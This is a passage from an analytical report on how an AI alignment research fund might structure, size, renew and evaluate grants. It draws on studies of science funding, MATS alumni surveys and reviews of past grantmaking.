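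*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of UK Medical Research Council awards with 406 applicants who reached the last stage and lost. Here too, winners raised much more research income afterwards but did not publish more or get more citations. The study left out losers who had won a similar award elsewhere, which should have made the winners look better.

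Women who won got more citations than women who lost, while men did not. This difference between women and men is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest a plausible cause. Of 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award, and women valued the award's protected time. An alignment fund can easily let people pause a grant for a birth or an illness.

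These comparisons are reliable only if the funder sticks closely to its cutoff, and Ginther and Heggeness (2020) warn in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* that many science funders don't. If staff pick promising people from just below the line, the winners near the line will already be better than the losers before they get any money.

An alignment fund should give little weight to an applicant's earlier grants, because someone who won a grant may have been no better than the applicant ranked just below. Bol and colleagues question whether reviewers should see an applicant's past grants at all. A fund should also write to people who narrowly missed out and ask them to apply again, because many won't do so unprompted.

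### Whether an early rejection makes people stronger

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found an apparent benefit in being turned down for a grant. It compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a large NIH grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the top 5% in their field by citations, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

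To test whether the losers were ahead only because the weakest of them had dropped out, Wang and colleagues removed winners who had published many papers but few hits, until the same share of each group remained. The losers were still ahead, so Wang and colleagues concluded that dropout could not explain the whole gap and that failure had probably taught people something.

This test can fail if poor research results make losers more likely to leave but don't affect whether winners leave. Suppose each group has 100 people who publish equally often, and losing improves nobody's work. In each group, half have a good run, in which 20% of their papers are hits, and half have a poor run, in which 10% are. Ten winners leave at random, and the remaining 90 have a hit rate of 15%. Twenty-two losers leave, all after a poor run, and the remaining 78 have a hit rate of 16.4%. Removing 12 winners who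 had a poor run makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' hit rate to only 15.8%, so the losers still look better.

The gap in that example is smaller than the real one, so it doesn't rule out some benefit from failure. But RoRI's larger study found little robust evidence of a benefit, and suggests that rejected applicants may reapply mainly when their work has gone well. Funders should not reject people in the hope that failure will help them, but they can reasonably treat someone who kept working after a rejection and reapplied with good results as a strong applicant.

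### The New Zealand trial

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison than a cutoff, because only chance decides who wins. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, all of whom had entered the lottery for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (95% interval 0.79 to 1.43).

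The trial's results are therefore consistent with the grant cutting output by a third or raising it by more than a third. A 15% gain like the one from NIH fellowships is well within that range. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive but values the trial as a proof of concept, according to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford. His group is now working with the British Academy, whose lottery involves many more people.

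Even a precise answer would apply poorly to alignment, because a grant could easily matter more to someone living on savings than to a salaried academic, though no trial has tested this.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change direction freely, and the first review is lenient. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they look for other support. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for specific projects and are harder to renew after a failure.

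*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 of the institute's scientists with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble them. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues interpret these flops as a sign of riskier research, but scientists who publish 39% more papers would be expected to have about 39% more flops anyway. The topics of the institute scientists' papers also changed more after the appointment, which is better evidence of exploration.

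The institute also gives its scientists generous budgets and a famous name, so patience may account for only part of their success. And it could wait for results because it already knew they could do research, since its selection jury looks for a high-impact paper written without the candidate's former mentor. A fund doesn't know this about someone who has never finished a project.

The theory behind the study is more useful for early-career grants. Gustavo Manso showed that a funder encourages people to explore by tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and giving prompt feedback. It helps if the funder can promise to keep funding someone after a bad start, even if stopping would look sensible then. A researcher who must show results after four months will choose a question she can answer by then.

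### One long grant or a short one with renewal

A short first grant lets the fund try more people and spend the rest of its money on those who do well, an advantage that Manso's argument leaves out. Suppose the fund has $600,000 and pays $5,000 a month per person. Suppose also that a fifth of the people it picks would become productive researchers after twelve months' support, but none would after only four. The fund could give ten people twelve months each, or it could start more people on four months, review their work, and pay the most promising for another eight.

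The result depends on how well the four-month review predicts who will succeed. The table assumes that review scores and research ability follow bell curves.

| Design | People who start | People who get 12 months | Productive researchers if the review is worthless | If it correlates at 0.3 with ability | If it correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months for everyone | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
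| Four months, then renew the best half | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Four months, then renew the best three quarters | 12 | 9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Renewing half breaks even when the correlation is 0.3. Four months of real work should reveal more than an afternoon's work sample, which correlates at about 0.33 with performance in ordinary jobs. But the fund has already selected these people, so the differences between them are smaller and harder to see. The true correlation could be above or below 0.3.

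Renewing three quarters of grantees is safer than renewing half. It gains almost as much if the review is accurate and loses less if it isn't. It also suits reviewers, who are better at recognising hopeless work than at ranking good work. And researchers who know that most grantees continue have less reason to choose safe projects.

The table leaves out people who would refuse a four-month grant. An engineer with a mortgage may leave her job for a year's funding but not for four months' worth. If one in seven people who would have succeeded turned down the offer, the review would need a correlation of about 0.5 for the fund to break even when it renews half the grants. A fund can reduce this problem by promising twelve months and keeping the right to stop after four if there is clearly no progress. This costs the same as renewing three quarters of the grants, but the offer is much easier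 to accept.

### What the stipend has to cover

A stipend should cover ordinary living costs where the researcher will work. If it is too low, the fund will mostly attract people with savings or rich parents. The stipend doesn't need to match the $3,850 a week that AI companies pay their fellows, because anyone who can get one of those places needs the fund less.

Taxes can make an otherwise adequate grant too small. If a researcher needs $5,000 a month to live on and owes a quarter of her income in tax and social contributions, she needs a grant of $6,667 a month, or $40,000 for six months instead of $30,000. Countries differ in whether they treat grants as scholarships, gifts or self-employment income, and a recipient who guesses wrong may find a year later that she owes thousands of dollars. The fund should pay for an hour with an accountant before it settles the amount. It should also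 offer monthly payments, because a lump sum that falls in a single tax year may be taxed at a higher rate.

Health insurance matters most in countries where people get it through an employer. An American who leaves a job usually has to buy her own, and the cost depends on her age, family and where she lives. The fund should ask for a quote and add it to the budget, instead of expecting everyone to manage on the same stipend.

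A grant doesn't give anyone the right to live or work in a country. Many work visas depend on a particular employer, so an immigrant who resigns to do independent research may have to leave within weeks. Student visas often restrict paid work. The fund should ask about visa status on the application form and pay for legal advice where the answer is unclear. Sometimes the only solution is a host institution that can sponsor a visa, or a grant to work from the applicant's home country.

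### Milestones, renewal and the gap between grants

Short grants work poorly when funding decisions are slow. If a decision can take three and a half months, a researcher with a four-month grant has to apply for renewal after two weeks to avoid a gap in funding, before she has done anything worth reviewing.

Renewals therefore need a faster route. At the end of the third month, the recipient could send two pages and her best piece of work, which might be a single experiment. Two reviewers, one of whom has never met her, would read them, get a comment from her adviser and answer within two weeks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute keeps its reviews short in a similar way, by asking for only five papers from the past five years and a brief plan.

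If the fund decides not to renew a grant, it should keep paying the researcher for a while. Two more years after a five-year appointment is proportionally the same as about seven weeks after a four-month grant. Six weeks at $5,000 a month costs $7,500 per person. In the design that renews three quarters of grants, three people would need this support, which would cost less than 4% of the budget in total. Researchers then wouldn't have to spend the fourth month applying for jobs in case the review goes badly.

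Milestones should be questions to settle rather than results to deliver, so that the recipient can meet them even if the answer is no. For example, "find out whether the published effect appears in a second model" is a better milestone than "publish a paper on the effect." The recipient should be free to change direction without permission, as long as she explains why in her next report.

| Recipient | First grant | Review | What should earn a renewal |
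|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no finished research | Three or four months | End of the third month | A completed replication, or a clear account of why it failed, and a sensible next question |
| Someone with one or two finished projects | Twelve months, which the fund can stop after four | Third and ninth months | Careful work on a question that still looks worth asking |
| Someone who has finished hard work alone | Twelve to twenty-four months | Three months before the end | Serious attempts at the problem, including failed ones |

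Ruth, the logician whose plan most readers dislike, belongs in the last row. From a review at four months, the fund would only learn again that most people dislike her plan.

Renewals also take money away from newcomers. If a fund supports 40 people at a time on one-year grants and renews three quarters of them each year, it has room for only ten new people a year. If it still renews three quarters of first-year grantees but renews nobody twice, it has room for about 23. A firm limit would be a mistake for work that no employer or other funder will support, but after two years the fund should ask why the person still needs its money. If another source of income is realistic, the fund can taper its support, such as by paying half the stipend for six months while the researcher looks for that income.

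### Computing budgets

Living costs used to take up almost all of a small grant. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. The computing money came to $200 per working day. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 60 working days, that would be $144,000, twelve times a MATS fellow's computing budget.

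Over a year of 250 working days, the OpenAI rate comes to $600,000, as much as the living costs of all ten people in the twelve-month example. The rate is also rising quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was just over $600 a day in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions researchers who use up to $23,000 a day.

An independent researcher may not need nearly this much. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below list prices, and its researchers have little reason to be frugal with their employer's product. Many useful alignment experiments run on small models. But a researcher who is funded for twelve months with only $500 for computing may spend half the year on work that agents could have done in a week.

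It makes sense to keep the computing budget separate from the stipend, so that recipients don't have to choose between an experiment and the rent, and the fund can take back what they don't use. Because prices and models change too fast to set a sensible budget a year ahead, a fund could start a newcomer at $1,000 a month and answer requests for more within a week, based on the results of a small version of the experiment.

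Companies may also cover some of the cost. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits work only on the company's own service, so they can help a researcher fine-tune such models but not study a competitor's closed one.

### Slow careers and fast AI

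Some people doubt that it is still worth training researchers who will need years to become good. Careers build slowly. In the Dutch programme, narrow winners were €40,000 ahead after four years and €180,000 ahead after eight. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032, and AI may be doing most alignment research by then.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance each year of making a particular person's research unnecessary. The chance that the work still needs a human is then 89% after six months and 33% after five years. For the longer training to be worthwhile, someone who trains for five years would have to be about 2.7 times as valuable afterwards as someone who trains for six months. If the yearly chance is only 5%, the ratio is 1.3. People who disagree about PhDs in alignment often disagree mainly about this yearly chance.

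AI agents may also take over the jobs that beginners usually get. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. A senior researcher may now give an agent the tasks that once went to a newcomer. Some of the money for the newcomer's stipend might then be better spent on computing for the senior researcher.

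But the same agents fail at three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the work that runs finished models. Fortune reported that the agents needed human help for more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reported that OpenAI admitted it does not yet know how to fully automate AI research while keeping the systems aligned. If AI produces far more safety research, somebody has to judge whether it is right, and it would be unwise to leave that entirely to the companies that sell the models.

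AI can shorten training as well. A physicist who would have spent four months learning to write experiment code can now have an agent write it and spend that time learning which experiments are worth running. The arithmetic above also understates the value of PhDs, because students do research during their training. If AI progress slows, a field that stopped training people in 2026 will be short of experienced researchers in 2032, and more funding won't produce them quickly.

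Transitions of up to a year are probably still worth funding under either view, since most of their value comes soon. A fund should be more selective about PhDs and other long training. It can favour students who will work on alignment from the first year, and commit to one year of funding at a time, with six months' notice before it stops. It should also ask every applicant which parts of the plan an AI agent could already do, then pay for the computing for those parts and the applicant's time on the rest.

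## Finding out what the grants achieved

A fund learns from a renewal review whether one researcher is making progress, but not whether it chose the right people or whether they would have done the same work without its money. To answer those questions, it has to follow its recipients after the last payment and compare them with people it turned down.

### What the usual measures capture

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Effect of cheap AI-written papers |
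|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Whether someone finishes projects | Authors can split one result into several papers or add each other's names | Very large, since anyone can produce more of them |
| Citations | Whether other researchers noticed the work | Friends cite each other, and popular topics get more | Large, because every extra paper adds a list of references |
| Forum posts | Early ideas and negative results that journals rarely take | Upvotes favour well-known authors and welcome conclusions | Very large, since no reviewer stands in the way |
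| Jobs in the field | Whether an employer wants the person | "AI safety" can mean almost any job at an AI company | Small, unless employers count papers |
| Organisations founded | Initiative, and skill at persuading funders | Anyone can register one, and each co-founder may count it | Small |
| Mentor ratings | Daily work that outsiders never see | A mentor's general liking for a fellow affects every score | Small, if the mentor watched the work happen |
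| Expert ratings of finished work | The quality of the work itself | Experts prefer their own approach and may recognise the author | Moderate, because polished text can hide a weak idea |

A paper used to be useful evidence mainly because it was hard to write. Suppose a fifth of a fund's recipients are good researchers, and that within a year 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others publish something. Then half of those who publish are good researchers. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 80%, only 23% of those who publish are good, barely more than the 20% among all recipients. Comparisons over time also stop working, because recipients in 2027 will publish more than recipients in 2023 even if the fund hasn't become better at choosing them.

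Citations also arrive late. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) tracks alumni papers by round. Fellows in round 5.0 averaged 41.7 citations, while those in round 9.0, who had had about six months to publish, averaged 2.2. Results also vary widely around these averages, since the median round 5.0 fellow had one paper.

Funders can score research plans instead of waiting for results, but the scores may not predict those results well. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) found that reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans correlated at 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 with whether the fellows later published. Each figure could be off by about 0.2, and many fellows in the latest round had not had time to publish, so a weak correlation is still possible.

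Expert ratings of finished work are probably the best of these measures for a small fund. Three readers can each spend half an hour on a person's best piece of work without knowing whether the fund supported that person. One reader's score would be too noisy to rely on, as it is for applications. At least one reader should come from outside the author's line of research. Asking the author questions for ten minutes will also help show how much of the thinking was their own.

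### The MATS alumni surveys

MATS has published more than most programmes about what its alumni did next. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, with 49% working or interning in the field and 29% doing independent research. Of all respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

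With a reply rate of 46%, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not answer. The true share doing alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 was doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

MATS could have narrowed that range without tracking down all 85, by picking 40 at random and reaching every one of them. If half of the 40 were doing alignment work, the best estimate for all alumni would be 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 69%. A fund with limited time should pursue a random sample instead of sending everyone a fourth reminder, because the people who answer that reminder are still unrepresentative.

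In reply to a comment, MATS said that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up. It later advertised that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found about 80%, using 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay judged by eye whether each job counted and described the result as a rough indication. His sample included only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some of them were still in their fellowships.

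The definition of success matters as much as the reply rate. "Doing independent research" can describe someone with a grant and a good project, or someone between jobs. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some funders would count these jobs as useful influence and others as harm. A fund should therefore record each grantee's employer and role, so that readers with different views can apply their own definitions of success.

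Even a reliable figure of 80% would not separate what MATS taught people from how well it selected them. The survey included a direct question to alumni about this, and 78% answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to use, because someone who thinks there was a 10% chance of never writing the paper can honestly answer "possibly". Respondents also had to guess, as in the Fast Grants survey.

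One in ten respondents said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thirty per cent said they would have attended without a stipend, so the money itself may not have changed much for them. A few thought the programme had not helped them. One called the experience slightly negative because it left them feeling they had no place in the field, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job.

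MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, of which MATS (2026) analysed 106. Recent fellows had published less. In round 7.0, 70% of respondents reported a publication, compared with 40% in round 8.0, which had only just ended. MATS's later tracking of papers suggests that part of the gap arose because round 8.0 fellows had had less time to publish, so the gap does not show that they were worse. The tracking found publications for 63% of the people in the extension of round 8.0, while only 33% of survey respondents from that extension had reported one. However, the two sources cover different numbers of people and may count different things as publications.

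For older rounds, the tracking data give a rough check on whether survey respondents were typical. From round 5.0 to the extension of round 7.0, 78% of respondents reported a publication, while MATS found one for 73% of the fellows it tracked, even though tracked fellows had a few more months to publish. Respondents were therefore somewhat more productive than average, though probably not dramatically. The difference may be larger for employment, because people who had left the field had more reason to ignore the survey.

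Alumni also said how MATS had helped them:

| What MATS gave them | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

The analysis concludes that connections and validation mattered most and that alumni named skills less often, but skills rank first in its own table. The conclusion holds only if the counts for résumé, connections and references are added together, which counts some people two or three times. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni said MATS had helped them in hiring by improving their skills (49%) than by giving them visible credentials (38%).

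The employment figures are less reliable. According to the text, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but the table gives 83% to 100% for each round. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the extension of round 8.0 as working at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe. A fund that uses an AI tool to analyse its survey should have someone check the conclusions against the tables before publishing either.

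### Outside evaluations of the Long-Term Future Fund

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, evaluated 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched the web and two forums for each recipient and judged whether the grant had done what the fund hoped.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
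| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. If success means meeting expectations, the rate was at least 48%, and as high as 74% if all six unclear grants went well. Those six received 36% of the money. He first assumed that they had failed, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

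A scale based on expectations also can't show how large the successes were. A modest project that did what it promised scores better than an ambitious one that achieved half of its aims, even if the ambitious one did more good. A hits-based funder cares whether one of the 23 grants produced nearly all the value, but the table would look the same either way.

One of the successful grants shows how hard it is to judge impact from output. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere calculated that each view cost a few cents. But he thought it mattered more whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change, and he couldn't determine that.

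He kept most of his individual verdicts private because many recipients had taken sensible risks that failed, and he worried that a public and possibly mistaken judgement would hurt them. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) judged the fund mainly by its process. It found that the fund had good applicants and a good basic way of choosing among them, and recommended it to donors, but called for faster answers and better records of the reasons for each grant. The team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, much of it on planning and correspondence, which is enough time to judge whether a process looks sensible but not to find out what dozens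 of grants achieved.

Evaluators face other obstacles besides a lack of time. Drawing on the same project, Townsend (2023) explains in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that experts often disagree about whether a grant was good or bad for the world, that no agreed measures exist, and that some grants go to projects another funder would have supported anyway. He also saw only one application that the fund had examined thoroughly and then rejected, so he had little evidence about whether it was rejecting the right people.

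An evaluation can also become outdated when the staff change. Caleb Parikh wrote when closing the Long-Term Future Fund that its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) accordingly treats the Transformative AI Fund as new and does not apply the earlier evaluation to it. A fund should therefore record its results by reviewer as well as by year, so that if a reviewer moves to another fund, donors there will have some evidence about that person's judgement.

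### Funders' reviews of their own grants

Astral Codex Ten, which funds many causes besides AI, asks grant recipients to report on themselves. Its *ACX Grants Project Updates* reports that in the one-year review, recipients scored their progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". The score depends on what the recipient expected, so an overconfident person who does well may give a lower score than a modest person who does badly.

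Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* followed up again on both of the blog's early rounds, which cost about $3 million. Some recipients sent no update, and Astral Codex Ten could find nothing about at least two of their projects. It is more open about its failures than most funders. One recipient returned the money, and another attended World Health Organization meetings and then gave up on influencing how the organization chooses flu strains for vaccines.

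The review found lobbying groups especially impressive, but said this might just be because lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful. Its findings on science grants were the least certain, because a small programme can confirm that a paper exists but can't easily tell whether the paper changed anything, which is also a problem for alignment research.

The blog also roughly estimated what the grants were worth. Start-ups that came from them were worth about $50 million, and an early investor usually gets about 5%, or $2.5 million. These start-ups came from about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be worth another $10 million. It treats this only as a sanity check, since one company accounts for much of the $50 million. Market value is an especially poor guide to the value of alignment research, which often has no customers.

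The blog's most useful finding may be that when its grantmaker liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first step, the doubt was almost always right. This is from memory, though, and people tend to remember the doubts that proved correct. Forecasts written down at the time would have shown whether the claim was true.

Manifund's reviews show how much a review's method affects its conclusion. For *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), Manifund had an AI agent rank all its past grants to find the best ones, and used the agent's first five choices and its eighth. This is a quick way to decide which grants to examine, but an agent that searches the web will favour recipients who became well known. Manifund could just as easily have asked the agent for the ten most disappointing grants.

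Writing for Manifund in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) described three grants he liked and three that seemed a poor fit for regranting. Each of the latter three gave $100,000 or more to an organisation that already had other funders. One regrantor had given $250,000 to a project of the organisation he ran. Richardson thought the money might do good in all three cases, but doubted that regranting had been necessary.

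Richardson claimed less for the Timaeus grant than the calculation that values Manifund's share at $7.6 million. He thought the group would probably have received its later funding anyway, and credited the grant with starting the group several months sooner and making it more secure. Several months of a good research group's work could easily be worth $143,000. But a funder that only helped a group start some months sooner should not claim a share of everything the group did afterwards.

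### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Rejected applicants are the most obvious source of evidence about what happens without a grant. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking all of them whether their projects had made progress anyway. Suppose 60% of a fund's recipients and 35% of its rejected finalists are doing alignment research two years later. The gap of 25 percentage points combines the effect of the money with the effect of choosing better people. The fund can remove part of the selection effect by comparing recipients and rejected finalists with similar scores, though reviewers may also have acted on things the scores don't reflect.

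Rejected applicants have even less reason than alumni to answer a survey. The fund should use the application form to ask everyone for permission to contact them later, keep the survey to ten minutes and pay respondents $50. The questions should cover whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and what the person does now. If half of the rejected finalists found equivalent money within three months, the fund's own recipients probably could have too, and the fund should look for applicants whom other funders overlook.

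Forecasts give a fund evidence about each individual grant. Before the decision, each reviewer writes down two probabilities for every finalist, such as a 70% chance that the person will be doing full-time alignment research in two years with the grant and a 50% chance without it. The 20-point difference is the reviewer's estimate of what the grant would change. The fund can later check the first number against outcomes for the people it funded and the second against outcomes for the people it rejected, so reviewers need to give both numbers for everyone.

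The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a reviewer gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a reviewer gives ten recipients a 70% chance each and seven succeed, the score is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. A reviewer who had given the seven 90% and the other three 20% would score 0.02. Both reviewers got the overall success rate about right, but the second also predicted which recipients would succeed. With 40 grants a year, chance could easily move the success rate by 15 points either way, so a fund should wait two or three years before judging its reviewers on these scores.

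A fund can also compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, as the studies of science funders did. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a fictionalised list of grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, so its managers evidently knew which cases were close. They could have started such a comparison if they had followed the real applicants. This method measures the effect of funding on borderline applicants, which helps a fund decide whether to grow or shrink, but it may be a poor guide to the effect on the best applicants.

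Several funders can claim the same success even if each estimates its own impact perfectly. MATS and Manifund both list Apollo Research and Timaeus among their successes, and Timaeus told MATS that the programme had probably brought its research forward by more than a year. If a group needed both its training and its first grant to exist, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole group, so adding the two counts the group twice.

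The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. If a group needs two funders, only the second to arrive adds anything, and each is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit. This is a fair way to add up the results of a whole field. When deciding on one grant, the fund should still ask what would happen if it said no, given what the other funders are likely to do.

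### How large a trial has to be

A fund that compares the winners and losers of its draws needs a lot of people in each group. Suppose 30% of borderline applicants would be doing good alignment research in two years without a grant, and a grant raises this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

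Here *a* is the success rate without a grant, *b* is the rate with one, and *p* is their average. If *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.45, *n* is 163.

| Success rate with a grant (30% without) | People in each group | Years needed, with ten winners and ten losers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,377 | 138 |
| 40% | 356 | 36 |
| 45% | 163 | 17 |
| 60% | 42 | 5 |

A fund that makes 40 grants a year and awards ten of them by lottery would have ten winners and ten losers to compare each year. At that rate, it would take 17 years to detect an effect that most funders would be delighted with, and by then the field would have changed too much for the results to describe it.

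Support from other funders makes the problem worse. If 40% of the losers get equivalent support, their success rate rises from 30% to 36%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the trial needs 466 people in each group instead of 163. Missing replies increase the required sample further, and they bias the result if losers are harder to trace than winners.

Trials are even less suited to measuring whether grants make rare successes more likely. If a grant doubled someone's chance of a major breakthrough from 1% to 2%, a trial would need more than 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference. That is a serious limitation for hits-based funders. Staff at MATS found it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort produced most of its impact.

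Several funders could run a trial together. If five funds each drew ten winners and ten losers a year and asked them all the same questions, they would have 163 people in each group in a little over three years. The funds would have to either agree not to fund each other's losers for some months or accept a smaller difference between the groups. Accepting the smaller difference is better, because such an agreement is hard to justify when the losers are living on savings.

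A large fellowship could run such a trial alone. If MATS's mentors agreed to fill 30 of its roughly 120 places by lottery from 60 applicants they rated about equally, six rounds would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%. MATS would probably need a few more rounds in practice, because some applicants who lost the draw would get in at their next attempt, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

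A small fund that already draws lots should still track both winners and losers, because doing so costs little. After five years, with 50 people in each group, it could estimate the difference in success rates to within about 19 percentage points. A 40-point lead for the winners would be strong evidence that the grants work. If the groups did equally well, the fund could rule out a very large effect but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile.

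### The minimum record

The fund in the earlier examples, with 500 applicants, 120 finalists and 40 grants worth $2 million in total, could keep this record:

| When | What to record | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Permission to follow up, a personal email address, and what the applicant will do without the grant | Everyone |
| Before the decision | Each reviewer's separate scores and two forecasts | Finalists |
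| Decision | Two sentences of reasons, the final order, and whether lots or an exception decided the case | Finalists |
| End of the grant | The best piece of work and a short account of what failed | Recipients |
| One year after the decision | Current work, other funding, and whether the project went ahead | Finalists, funded or not |
| Two years after the decision | The same questions, plus blind ratings of each person's best work since applying | Finalists, funded or not |
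| Five years after the decision | A search for major successes | Everyone |

The one-year check is mainly for learning what other funding people received, while they still remember it. Two years is a better time to judge research, since MATS had found publications for only 14% of round 9.0 fellows after about six months. The five-year search should include people the fund rejected at screening. If one of them has done something important, the fund should reread the application and ask whether any reasonable reader could have noticed their promise.

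Answers to these surveys should not affect renewals, and the fund should tell recipients so, because otherwise they will report what they think the fund wants to hear. The fund can publish totals for each category and the reasons behind a few decisions, but it should name people whose projects failed only with their permission.

Writing down the scores and forecasts would take three reviewers about 12 hours in total, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. The two surveys would cost about $12,000 in payments and $6,000 in staff time. If 80 finalists had work to show after two years, three blind ratings of each finalist's work would cost another $12,000. The total is about 1.6% of the grant money, not counting the end-of-grant reports and the five-year search. A fund that can't afford all of this should still keep the permissions, scores and forecasts, because it can pay for a survey later but can't find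 out afterwards what its reviewers expected.
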